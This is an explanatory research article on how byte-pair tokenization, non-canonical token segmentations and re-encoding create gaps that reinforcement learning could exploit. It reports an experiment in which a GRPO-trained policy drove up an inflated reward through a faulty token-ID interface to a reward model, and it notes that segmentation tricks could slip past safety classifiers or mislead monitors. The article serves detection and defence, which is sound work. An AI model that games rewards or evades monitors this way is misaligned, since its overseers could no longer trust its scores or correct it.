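# Tokenization and reward hacking: can language models exploit the gap between tokens and text?

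## How text becomes tokens, and which part of the system reads which

A large language model is a program that predicts how a sequence of tokens continues. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, usually a word, a piece of a word or a few bytes, and each token has a number called its token ID. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into token IDs for the model to process and turns the model's output IDs back into text. Vocabularies have grown large, and *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, an AI alignment research agenda, reports that a recent model from Alibaba's Qwen team has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens.

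People work with text, as do many of the rules that score a model's answers during training and much of the software that screens those answers for harmful content. Text and tokens do not correspond one to one, so it matters which of them each component uses. It matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Such training tends to find whatever raises the score, including flaws in the scoring. A model might therefore learn to use the differences between tokens and text to collect reward, to pass a safety classifier (a model that labels inputs or outputs as acceptable or not), or to mislead a monitor (a person or model that reads its reasoning and actions to look for misbehaviour).

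### Byte-pair encoding

Most current language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding (BPE), a file compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and failed on any word outside them. This was a serious handicap in German, where speakers can form a single word for "sewage water treatment plant". A system with a vocabulary of word pieces can combine them to spell out unseen words.

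The procedure starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Hugging Face's lesson *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a corpus of five words: "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The most common adjacent pair is "u" + "g", which occurs 20 times (in "hug", "pug" and "hugs"), so "ug" becomes a new token and replaces the pair throughout the corpus. The most common pair is then "u" + "n", with 16 occurrences, so "un" joins the vocabulary. The third merge combines "h" + "ug", which occurs 15 times, into "hug". Merging continues until the vocabulary reaches a size the designer chose in advance.

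To tokenize new text, the program splits it into the smallest units and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "bug" becomes "b" + "ug", and the invented word "unhug" becomes "un" + "hug". This toy tokenizer cannot encode "mug", because the corpus had no "m". Practical systems avoid the problem by starting from the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store all text, so they can encode any character in any script. They also cut text into chunks beforehand, mostly at spaces and punctuation, and merge only within a chunk.

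The order of merges determines how text is split, so the split can look odd. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing", but its tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" + "hing".

### One text, many segmentations

A merge adds an item to the vocabulary and removes nothing. After the toy tokenizer has learned "hug", it still has "h", "u", "g" and "ug", so three token sequences spell the same word: "hug", "h" + "ug", and "h" + "u" + "g". Each way of splitting a text into vocabulary items is called a segmentation. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a real tokenizer. The string " cat", with its leading space, can be one token, a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by "c" and "at", among other segmentations.

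The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text, because the choices in separate words multiply. Ten words with three segmentations each allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, for the whole phrase. A text of n bytes has n − 1 places to cut, and so at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations. The vocabulary rules out most of these, but Vieira and colleagues still count hundreds for "Hello, world".

Of all the token sequences that decode to a given text, the tokenizer always produces the same one, called the canonical segmentation. The rest are non-canonical. Write E for encoding, the function from text to tokens, and D for decoding, the function from tokens to text. If the tokenizer is lossless, encoding a text x and then decoding it gives the text back, so D(E(x)) = x. But decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result may not give the same sequence back. Dong and Qin (2026) point out in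 *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* that the vocabulary of the Qwen2.5 models contains "The", "T" and "he" as tokens. The sequence ("T", "he") therefore decodes to the text "The", which encodes to the single token "The". In general, a token sequence z is non-canonical exactly when z ≠ E(D(z)).

The test has to run on the whole text because a tokenizer's preliminary chunking can depend on what comes later. Vieira and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the canonical form of two line breaks in a row is one token at the end of a text but two tokens when a word follows directly.

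A model's pretraining text passes through the tokenizer first, so it contains canonical sequences only. The model can produce other sequences all the same. Its last step converts internal scores into probabilities by a formula, the softmax, that never returns exactly zero, and so every token in the vocabulary keeps some chance of coming next, including "he" after "T". The probability that a model writes a given text is strictly the sum over all of its segmentations:

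p(x) = Σ p(z), over every z with D(z) = x.

The canonical tokenization usually accounts for most of a text's probability, and in the "Hello, world" example it was the most likely one. But a model can produce the same text from different token sequences, and a reader who sees only the text cannot tell which sequence it used.

Researchers can generate non-canonical input for study. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) starts with the canonical segmentation and selects each token independently with a fixed probability. It then splits each selected token into shorter vocabulary items, with all valid splits equally likely. At probability 0 the text stays canonical, and at 1 every token is selected for splitting. The markers that separate conversation turns stay intact, so that any change in the model's behaviour comes from the segmentation of the text itself.

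### One response on its way through the system

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and one sampled response is called a rollout. The policy samples token IDs one at a time, each conditioned on the IDs before it, and software then decodes the IDs into text. Suppose a rollout begins with the word "The", which the policy happens to write as "T" + "he". The decoded text doesn't show this split, but the list of IDs does, if it has been kept.

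The response is then scored. For a mathematics problem, a rule may compare the final answer with the correct one, which requires only the text. For tasks that are harder to check, developers use a reward model, which is a model trained to score responses. Its tokenizer can differ from the policy's, and the documentation of EasyDeL, a training library, lists separate text processors for reward models as an option. Usually, the reward model's tokenizer encodes the decoded text afresh, so the reward model processes "The" in its usual form. Some pipelines skip this step and pass token IDs directly, using a table that maps one vocabulary's IDs to the other's. In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the two routes for the same response, and treat a high score from the direct route and a low score from the text route as a warning sign.

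After scoring, a trainer adjusts the policy's parameters to make particular tokens more or less likely. If it has kept the sampled IDs, it computes the update on "T" and "he". If it has received only text, it must tokenize that text again, and it then computes the update on "The", a token that the policy did not sample. Turning sampled tokens into text and tokenizing the text again is called re-encoding. When re-encoding fails to restore the original sequence, engineers call this token drift, as defined in *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work in a computer terminal.

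Re-encoding is easy to introduce by accident when a model uses tools. The surrounding program has to decode the model's output to check whether it requests a tool, such as a calculator. It then runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the most natural way to write this loop is to tokenize the whole conversation again. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) warns against this because the update then uses a token sequence that the policy never produced, and no error message appears. A program that reads and rewrites a structured tool request may also alter its spacing or the order of its arguments, which changes the text as well as the tokens. Many agent programs never receive the token IDs at all. *Polar* (2026), which describes a system for training models inside existing agent software, notes that commercial interfaces may return only text or parsed tool requests. The remedy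 is to carry the original IDs unchanged from sampling to update, as *ProRL Agent* (2026) does.

Once the model is in use, a safety classifier may check each answer before the user gets it, and a monitor may read the reasoning that led to it. Both normally start from decoded text. A classifier or monitoring model applies its own tokenizer to that text, while a human monitor reads it directly.

| Part of the system | What it works on | Does "T" + "he" differ from "The" here? |
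|---|---|---|
| Policy | its own sampled token IDs | yes |
| Rule that checks an answer | decoded text | no |
| Reward model, usual arrangement | decoded text, encoded by its own tokenizer | no |
| Reward model that receives IDs directly | the policy's IDs, or a mapping of them | yes |
| Trainer that keeps the IDs | sampled token IDs | yes |
| Trainer that receives text | re-encoded text | no |
| Safety classifier or monitor | decoded text, usually re-encoded | no |

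### GRPO, the KL penalty and reward hacking

Many of the experiments on this subject use one training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. For each question the policy samples a group of responses, 64 in the original work. Each gets a reward r, and the method converts rewards into advantages by comparison within the group:

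advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the basic version, every token of a response receives that response's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much the change in a token's probability can count in one update. The earlier standard method, PPO, trained a second large model to estimate how good a response should be. GRPO does without this model by comparing each response with its group. Because GRPO judges responses only relative to their group, it often uses far more samples per question than related methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

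Because responses are compared with one another, an inflated reward for one also changes the advantages of the others. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 2, the third has the highest advantage, about +1.4. If the last response instead receives 10 through a flaw in the scoring, the mean rises from 2 to 4. The third response still has a reward of 3, but its advantage falls to about −0.3, so training now discourages it. Tian and colleagues observe that discounting the suspicious response afterwards does not fix this, because the inflated reward has already shifted the baseline for the other three.

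A common way to limit such developments is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. DeepSeekMath estimates the divergence for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If a token's probability is 1 in 1,000 under the reference model and 1 in 2 under the policy, the estimate is about 5.2. Multiplying by DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04 gives a penalty of about 0.2, which is small compared with an advantage of 1 or more.

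This penalty operates on tokens, so a policy that moves from "The" to "T" + "he" is penalized even though its text stays the same. DeepSeekMath's iterative variant weakens the penalty by resetting the reference to the current policy at the start of each training round, so earlier drift no longer counts. Many developers leave the penalty out. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for GRPO in the company's training library, lists a default coefficient of zero and describes omitting the penalty as common practice, because several studies found it unnecessary for good results.

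The original purpose of the KL penalty was to limit over-optimization of the reward model, which is a form of reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure, and it can happen without exploiting tokenization. Tian and colleagues study a case in medical question answering, where a judge with a checklist can reward an answer for covering each item superficially. A separate judge without the checklist rates the same answer on its substance, and the gap between the two ratings shows how much of the score comes from superficial coverage. Tokenization would be another place where score and quality can diverge, and the problem would be hard to notice because a person who inspects the high-scoring text might find nothing wrong with it.

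### Three gaps and two threats

The possible openings for reward hacking fall into three categories. One is that the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. If any part of the scoring depends on the split, a policy could raise its score by changing its tokens without changing its words.

Some vocabulary items also carry little learned meaning, and BPE itself can create them. In the corpus of Sennrich and colleagues, BPE produced the piece "safeguar" on the way to "safeguard", then merged every occurrence of it into the longer piece. If a model were trained on that text, "safeguar" would never appear as a token. Tokens this rare in training, known as glitch tokens, can cause erratic behaviour, and a reward model's score for a response that contains one may be close to arbitrary.

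Texts with the same meaning can also have different token counts. BPE merges frequent strings, so text that resembles the tokenizer's corpus is split into fewer tokens than other text. In the toy vocabulary above, "hug" is one token and "bun" is two. The ratio of another language's token count to English's for the same content, called the token premium, can be considerable, and it matters wherever a reward or a limit is based on token count.

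A text-only pipeline can remove only some of these gaps. Decoding and re-encoding erases a non-canonical segmentation, but it leaves in place a switch of language or an odd string that the reward model's tokenizer maps to a barely trained token. Both of these change the text, so a monitor could detect them.

The literature describes two threats. In the first, an outside attacker chooses the input to a finished model and looks for a form of it that gets past the safeguards. An attacker who runs an open model can also choose how the text is segmented, because they can feed the model any token IDs. Someone who types into a commercial service cannot, because the provider's tokenizer segments the text. The second threat comes from the policy itself, which picks its own output tokens and then conditions on them as it continues. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* argues that a model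 can therefore expose itself to non-canonical sequences that no user could have sent.

The main question here is whether a policy can drift towards an unusual segmentation, which can happen without the model planning it. Reinforcement learning amplifies whatever scores above the group's average. For the policy to drift, it must sometimes sample the unusual segmentation, that segmentation must score better on average than the alternatives, and the update must credit the tokens that the policy actually sampled. A trainer that re-encodes text doesn't meet the last condition, at least for the direct effect, because it gives "The" the credit that "T" + "he" earned. A trainer that preserves token IDs, as engineers recommend for good reasons, does meet it.

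Successful attacks are therefore only indirect evidence about policies. An attacker may search through thousands of segmentations for one that fools a particular classifier, and finding one proves that the weakness exists. Whether a policy would find it depends on how often the policy produces such segmentations and whether the classifier's output affects the reward.

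## Theory: when a reward can favour one segmentation of the same text

A reward pushes a policy towards an unusual segmentation most directly when that segmentation scores higher, on average, than the alternatives. A reward computed from the text alone gives every segmentation of a text the same score, but in the standard mathematical model, training still makes the common segmentation more frequent relative to the rare one.

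### A reward computed from text alone

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a question. It writes the correct answer in canonical form with probability 0.45, the same answer in a non-canonical form with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for correct text and 0 for wrong text, so the mean reward is 0.5. Each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and the softmax turns the three logits into probabilities.

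Training moves the logits along the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the mean reward fastest. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give its exact form for this setting. The logit of a response with probability p and reward r moves in proportion to

p × (r − mean reward).

| Response | Probability | Reward | Reward minus mean | Change in logit |
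|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, canonical | 0.45 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.225 |
| Correct, non-canonical | 0.05 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.025 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.250 |

Both correct versions exceed the mean reward by the same amount, but the canonical one is nine times as likely, so its logit rises nine times as much. After one step of exactly this size, the three probabilities are about 0.561, 0.051 and 0.388. The canonical version is now eleven times as likely as the other correct one, up from nine. This reward therefore does not push the policy towards odd segmentations.

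The non-canonical version became slightly more frequent, rising from 5% to 5.1% of all responses, because correct answers became more frequent in both segmentations. Anyone who tracks the raw rate of unusual tokens during training could mistake such a rise for drift. The better measure is the non-canonical share of responses with the same text, which fell from 10% to 8.3%.

Real training estimates the gradient from samples. *Small steps no more* (2025) analyses an algorithm that samples one response at a time and whose average update equals the exact gradient. In the example, drawing the canonical answer changes the three logits by +0.55, −0.05 and −0.5. Drawing the non-canonical answer changes them by −0.45, +0.95 and −0.5, and drawing a wrong answer changes nothing because its reward is zero. These updates, weighted by how often each draw occurs, average to the figures in the table. The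 non-canonical answer is drawn only one time in twenty, but each draw raises its logit sharply, so a short run could favour either version by chance. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 here, so in a large group all three changes double and their proportions stay the same.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proves the general version. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their values of p × (r − mean reward), where p is an outcome's probability and r is its reward. So if two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more likely one gains probability relative to the other. In the paper's test on a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region.

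They call such collapse inevitable, which is too strong for outcomes with equal rewards. The pull towards collapse depends on some responses earning less than others, and if every response earns the same reward, the logits don't change. Once wrong answers have fallen to 2%, with the correct ones still split nine to one, the gap between the two logit changes shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.016.

A KL penalty changes where training ends up. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from a known result: the best policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

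(probability under the reference model) × exp(reward / β),

where β is the penalty's coefficient. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the ratio they had in the reference model. With DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04, the optimum in the example is 90% canonical, 10% non-canonical and almost no wrong answers. The penalty stops the canonical version from gaining further, but it doesn't favour the other one either.

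### What would create a pull

A reward model that receives the policy's token IDs directly can score the two versions differently. Suppose it happens to give the non-canonical version 2 instead of 1. The mean reward rises to 0.55, and the logit changes become +0.2025, +0.0725 and −0.275. The canonical version's logit still rises more at first, although that version now receives half the reward of the non-canonical one. The non-canonical version's logit rises more from the first step only if its reward exceeds about 3.9.

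Mei and colleagues prove that exact-gradient training converges to the best response from any starting point, so given enough steps, the higher-reward segmentation prevails even if it starts out rare. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the remaining shortfall in expected reward after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best response has during training. For c = 0.05 the bound is 400/t, and for c = 0.001 it is 1,000,000/t. The actual shortfall may be smaller, but these bounds indicate how much a segmentation's initial rarity could slow convergence to it.

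Under the KL formula, an extra reward of d for the non-canonical version multiplies its odds against the canonical one by exp(d/β). At β = 0.04, an extra 0.09 is enough to overcome the initial nine-to-one ratio and make the two equally common at the optimum. A ratio of a thousand to one would require an extra 0.28. A small flaw in the scoring can therefore determine where training would eventually settle, while rarity affects whether a run of practical length gets there.

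Rewards or penalties based on token count also differ between the two versions, since splitting a word adds tokens. The update rule can depend on token count even when the reward does not. In the GRPO-style objective that Dong and Qin test, each response's contribution is an average over its tokens, so a token in a long response carries less weight than one in a short response. Splitting the words of a wrong answer would therefore weaken the update that lowers each token's probability.

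Methods that encourage variety could favour odd segmentations more directly. One common method adds an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability widely. Mei and colleagues prove that training with such a bonus converges to a policy in which a response's probability depends only on its reward, not on its initial frequency. With a bonus of weight 1, the example would end at about 42% canonical, 42% non-canonical and 16% wrong.

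The number of segmentations starts to matter for longer texts. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied policies that build molecules step by step, where many sequences of steps can lead to the same molecule. They proved that a family of methods meant to sample molecules in proportion to reward instead samples them in proportion to reward times the number of sequences that lead to them. If the same counting applied to tokens, a phrase with 59,049 segmentations would be sampled 59,049 times as often as an equally rewarded phrase with one segmentation, and nearly all of those samples would be non-canonical.

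The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose for collapse has a similar risk. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's frequency, so that rare good outcomes get more credit. If a developer counted each token sequence as a separate outcome, the logit changes in the example would be +0.1 for the canonical version and +0.9 for the non-canonical one. If the developer counted decoded texts instead, both versions would count as the same outcome, and the non-canonical one would get no extra credit for being rarer.

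A reward computed only from the text can still favour an unusual split if the split comes early and affects what the policy writes next. Suppose a policy starts with "The" 90% of the time and then answers correctly 50% of the time, and starts with "T" + "he" 10% of the time and then answers correctly 60% of the time. The mean reward is 0.51. The logit for "The" falls by 0.009 and the logit for "T" rises by the same amount, so training moves towards the split. This is plausible, since *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* reports programming problems that a model solved only when its prompt had a non-canonical segmentation. This drift would raise real accuracy, so it would not be reward hacking, but it would leave unusual tokens that a reader of the text could not detect.

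### Detecting inflated scores

Tian and colleagues define inflation in a reward that depends on token IDs by comparing two scores from the same reward model. The observed score comes from the route the pipeline uses, and the canonical score comes from the route through decoded text. The discrepancy is the observed score minus the canonical score. A positive discrepancy is extra reward that the response would not have received through the text route.

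The first part of Tian and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 concerns a developer who records only observed scores. For any distribution of these scores, they construct two situations that produce it. In the honest situation, a response with an observed score of 8 also has a canonical score of 8. In the inflated one, every canonical score is lower than the observed score by a fixed amount, say 5, so the same response has a canonical score of 3. A detector receives the same distribution of scores in both situations, so it flags responses equally often. If it flags 5% of honest responses, it also flags 5% of inflated ones and misses the other 95%. Clipping the scores, taking medians or normalizing them within a group cannot help, because these operations use only the observed scores.

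This rules out a detector that uses only scores and no prior knowledge. It does not rule out detection by a developer who knows that honest responses rarely score above some level, or who reads the responses, because the detector in the construction has neither kind of information.

A second score gives some of the missing information, and the second part of the theorem limits how much. For any test based on discrepancies, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and inflated discrepancies. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If inflation adds the same amount to both scores, the discrepancy doesn't change, so the distance is zero and the test is no better than guessing. For example, a response that deserves 3 on both routes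 but gets 8 on both has a discrepancy of zero, the same as if it had been scored honestly.

There are many such shared errors, which Tian and colleagues place outside the scope of their method. A flattering tone, useless padding, or a string that becomes a glitch token stays in the text and can raise both scores. Comparing the two routes can expose a score that depends on how the IDs reach the reward model, but it cannot show that the canonical score measures quality well.

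Honest responses can also have nonzero discrepancies, so a developer needs a threshold. Tian and colleagues set it using trusted examples. With 99 trusted examples and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest discrepancy. A new honest discrepancy is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This requires the new response to be statistically interchangeable with the trusted ones, and training undermines that by changing what the policy writes. If the distribution of honest discrepancies shifts by a total variation distance of 0.1, the bound on false alarms rises from 5% to 15%. STAR-GRPO, the training method built on this comparison, uses the threshold to decide when to give a rollout less influence.

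### Whether reweighting can make two segmentations equivalent

Re-encoding raises a separate problem, because the tokens in the update may differ from those the policy sampled. Trainers already correct for several other mismatches by giving some tokens more weight than others, but Dong and Qin prove that, in a simplified model, no weighting can correct this one.

The smallest case has four possible texts: aa, ab, ba and bb. A coarse tokenization treats each text as one token, so its policy is a single table row with four logits. A fine tokenization treats each character as a token, so its policy has three rows: one for the first character, one for the second character after a, and one for the second character after b. Both policies start with the same probabilities for the four texts, and both train on one sampled text, ab.

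A gradient step with weight λ adds λ to the logit of the sampled token, then lowers every logit in the same row, including the sampled token's, by λ times that token's probability. Suppose ba has probability 0.3 and bb has probability 0.2. In the coarse table, a step with λ = 1 lowers the logit of ba by 0.3 and that of bb by 0.2, so the ratio of ba to bb falls from 1.5 to about 1.36, although neither text was in the sample. In the fine table, this ratio depends only on the row after b. The step doesn't change that row because the sampled text begins with a, so the ratio stays at 1.5.

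The two tables can therefore agree only if the coarse step has weight zero. The fine step must then also leave all four probabilities unchanged. A nonzero weight on its first row would change how often texts begin with a, and a nonzero weight on the row after a would change how often b follows, so both weights must be zero. The proof makes no assumption about how the weights arise, so it covers weights based on token probability, response length, the advantage, clipping or the probability of the whole sequence.

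The condition is that ba and bb differ in probability or, more generally, that two texts below an unsampled prefix do. When they are equally likely, the coarse step lowers both by the same amount and agreement becomes possible. If all four texts start at 25%, a coarse step of weight 1 matches a fine step with weights of about 0.62 on the first row and 1 on the row after a. A practical rule can't rely on equal probabilities because it has to work from any starting distribution. Dong and Qin show that a rule that always produces agreement and whose weights vary continuously with the starting distribution must give zero everywhere.

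The result also depends on using the full gradient. If an update raised the sampled tokens without lowering the rest of the row, the coarse step would not change the ratio of ba to bb. A weighting that accounts for the later tokens could then make the two tables agree in this example, at least for small steps.

The theorem concerns exact agreement. With λ = 0.01, the log ratio of ba to bb changes by only 0.001, which might make no practical difference. The theorem also does not show which update is better or imply that training on re-encoded text favours any particular segmentation. Its consequence for reward hacking is indirect. A developer who wants the update to match what the policy sampled has to keep the token IDs, because no reweighting in this model can produce the same update from another segmentation.

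### Networks that share parameters

A language model computes all its logits from one set of parameters instead of storing separate logits for each prefix, so an update computed on one segmentation also changes the probabilities of others. The first part of Theorem 3.1 and its limit on paired scores still apply, because they concern scores and make no assumption about how the policy works. The softmax example and the theorem on reweighting, however, rely on separate logits.

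*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies a simple form of sharing, in which each response's logit is a weighted sum of its numerical features. In a table, a response's logit rises if its reward is above the mean and falls if it is below. This rule no longer holds with shared weights, so the proof tracks the gaps between pairs of logits instead.

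In the softmax example, suppose that a push of 1 on either correct version's logit moves the other version's logit by 0.8, and that neither push affects the wrong answer. If each version responds to its own push with strength 1, the canonical logit rises by 0.245 and the non-canonical one by 0.205. The canonical version still gains, but much more slowly than in the table. If the non-canonical version responds to its own push with strength 3, its logit rises by 0.255 and it overtakes the canonical one, even though the reward still depends only on text. Sharing can therefore weaken or reverse the common segmentation's advantage, depending on the network's internal features.

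There is evidence that real networks share much, but not everything, between segmentations. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* compares the internal states that the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 produces for different segmentations of the same prompt. Training reduced the differences in the early and middle layers, but the final layer increased them.

Parameter sharing also breaks the central step in Dong and Qin's proof. In a network, a training step on ab can change the predictions after b, because the same parameters produce both. The two updates might agree more or less closely than in the tables. The tables also start with identical probabilities for every text, whereas a trained network already gives different probabilities to different segmentations of the same text. The disagreement in networks therefore has to be measured, and Dong and Qin found substantial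 disagreement under all five training objectives they tested.

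## Experiments that train a policy against a reward model

A reward computed from token IDs can, in theory, train a policy to produce responses that score well only because of how the IDs reach the reward model. Tian and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by connecting a policy to a reward model through a deliberately faulty interface. They trained the policy with ordinary GRPO and compared the results with those of their own method, STAR-GRPO.

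### Training through a faulty interface

The policy was Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion and builds on Alibaba's Qwen3. The two models have different vocabularies, so the same token ID can stand for unrelated strings in each. Decoding the response to text and retokenizing it for the reward model usually avoids this problem, but the faulty interface passed the token IDs across unchanged. If ID 5,000 were part of an English word in the policy's vocabulary and a Chinese character in the reward model's, the reward model would process the Chinese character.

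This fault is cruder than a non-canonical segmentation because the reward model scores a different string from the one the policy wrote. A non-canonical segmentation such as "T" + "he" still spells "The" for any model that shares the vocabulary. The experiment therefore tests whether GRPO exploits a reward that depends on token IDs, not whether reward models give higher scores to unusual splits of the same words.

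The training prompts were 10,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. At each update, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts. Every five updates, the experimenters tested it on 100 separate validation prompts, again with eight responses each. They included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of DeepSeekMath's, so it constrained the policy only weakly.

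Under ordinary GRPO, the average observed score (the score through the faulty interface) rose from −1.894 to 9.641 by update 855, compared with 8.9 for a reference answer. The responses also grew longer. By update 235, when the policy had sampled about 120,000 training responses, they averaged 2,048 tokens, the maximum length.

The logs of this run contain only observed scores. A developer who watched these scores alone would have seen steady progress, which is the situation that the first part of Theorem 3.1 describes, although responses stuck at the length limit would have been a warning. The run demonstrates a large gain on a measure with no sound connection to the policy's writing, but it does not show how far the writing deteriorated, because nobody recorded how the reward model would have scored the same responses as text.

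### How STAR-GRPO treats a suspicious score

STAR-GRPO scores every rollout through both the faulty interface and the text route. The text route also normalizes the decoded response by replacing variant characters, such as full-width letters, with their standard forms, deleting invisible characters and making the spacing uniform.

The method then computes the discrepancy D, the observed score minus the canonical score. To learn which discrepancies are normal, Tian and colleagues collected one response to each of 1,000 further WildChat prompts. They used 70% of these responses to estimate the typical discrepancy m and its spread s, separately for six categories of response, and the other 30% to set a threshold q. Each new rollout gets a standardized discrepancy

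S = (D − m) / s

and a reliability weight

w = exp(−max(0, S − q)).

The threshold in this experiment was about 1.79. A rollout with S at or below 1.79 keeps its full weight of 1, while one with S = 4 has a weight of 0.11 and one with S = 6 about 0.015. A negative discrepancy never lowers the weight, because the method targets only inflation.

The weight first enters the group's baseline. STAR-GRPO compares each reward with a weighted estimate instead of a plain average, so doubtful rollouts count for less. The estimate is also robust, meaning that the pull of a distant score levels off as the distance grows. The distance between a rollout's score and this baseline then becomes a number between −1 and 1:

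φ = x / √(1 + x²), where x = 2 × (score − baseline) / (√n × spread).

Here n is the effective number of rollouts in the group, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The method estimates a single spread for the whole batch, because a group's eight scores are too few for a stable estimate.

The weight enters a second time when the method computes the update:

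advantage = average weight × (w / root-mean-square weight) × φ.

The root-mean-square weight is never smaller than the average weight, so a rollout's advantage is never larger in magnitude than its weight. A rollout with a weight of 0.11 has an advantage of at most 0.11 in magnitude, whatever score the reward model gave it.

The average weight at the front of the formula reduces the influence of groups in which every rollout looks suspicious. Without it, a low weight common to all eight rollouts would cancel out in the division, and the group would train the policy at full strength. The method also skips any group whose total weight is below a minimum, which the experimenters set at 1. For example, it skips a group of eight rollouts with weights of 0.11 each, because they add up to only 0.88.

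With STAR-GRPO, a developer still has to choose whether to keep the observed score as the reward and discount the doubtful cases, or to use the canonical score instead. Tian and colleagues used the canonical score for the token-interface experiment, mildly compressed to stay between −10 and 10.

### A group with one inflated score

In the earlier example, four responses deserve rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 2, but a flaw in the scoring raises the last reward to 10. The last response therefore has a discrepancy of D = 8. If trusted responses have a typical discrepancy of 0 with a spread of 2, then S = 4 and the last response's weight is 0.11. The others have no discrepancy and keep a weight of 1. The table shows the advantages under ordinary GRPO and both versions of STAR-GRPO, with the batch-wide spread of scores set to 1 and the compression left out.

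| Observed score | Canonical score | Weight | GRPO, observed score as reward | STAR-GRPO, observed score as reward | STAR-GRPO, canonical score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.85 | −0.68 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.57 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −0.28 | +0.65 | +0.67 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.11 | +1.70 | +0.10 | 0 |

Ordinary GRPO discourages the best of the four responses, as before. When STAR-GRPO keeps the observed score as the reward, the baseline drops to about 2.06. The best response regains a clearly positive advantage, and the inflated response keeps only a small advantage.

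When the canonical score is the reward, the inflated 10 is no longer used as a reward, and the last response gets an advantage of zero, as an average answer should. The weights then barely affect the advantages. If all four weights were 1, the advantages would be nearly the same, at −0.71, 0, +0.71 and 0.

### How much canonical scoring achieves alone

The results followed the pattern in the last column of the table. Under STAR-GRPO, the average canonical score on the validation prompts rose from 3.121 to 4.902, while the observed score ended at −0.570 instead of 9.641. The policy did not exploit the faulty interface, but it had no incentive to, because the observed score was not its reward. The weights rarely had much effect, since their average stayed between 0.985 and 1 throughout training, although the lowest weight for a single rollout was 0.105.

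An appendix to the study reports a control run that separates the two parts of the defence. The run used ordinary GRPO with the canonical score as the reward and no reliability weights. Except in the first and last rows, the figures below are averages over the validation checks from updates 805 to 855.

| Measure | STAR-GRPO | GRPO on the canonical score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in canonical validation score by update 855 | 1.781 | 3.236 |
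| Canonical score | 4.808 | 6.224 |
| Observed score | −0.561 | −1.865 |
| Response length in tokens | 1,881 | 372 |
| Training responses cut off at the length limit, update 855 | 92% | 12% |

The simpler method gained almost twice as much with far shorter answers. Encoding the text properly was therefore enough to stop the exploit in this setting. The simpler method also needs only one reward-model call per rollout instead of two.

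The comparison does not prove that the weights did harm. The control averaged the training loss within each response before averaging across responses, while STAR-GRPO pooled all the tokens in a batch. Pooling gives long responses more influence, which may account for part of the difference in length. There was only one run of each method, and the two runs started from different validation samples. Tian and colleagues therefore treat the control as a diagnostic rather than a test of which method is better. Still, the token-interface experiment gives no evidence that the weights improved on plain canonical scoring. The canonical scores also come from a reward model, and no independent judge assessed the answers from either run.

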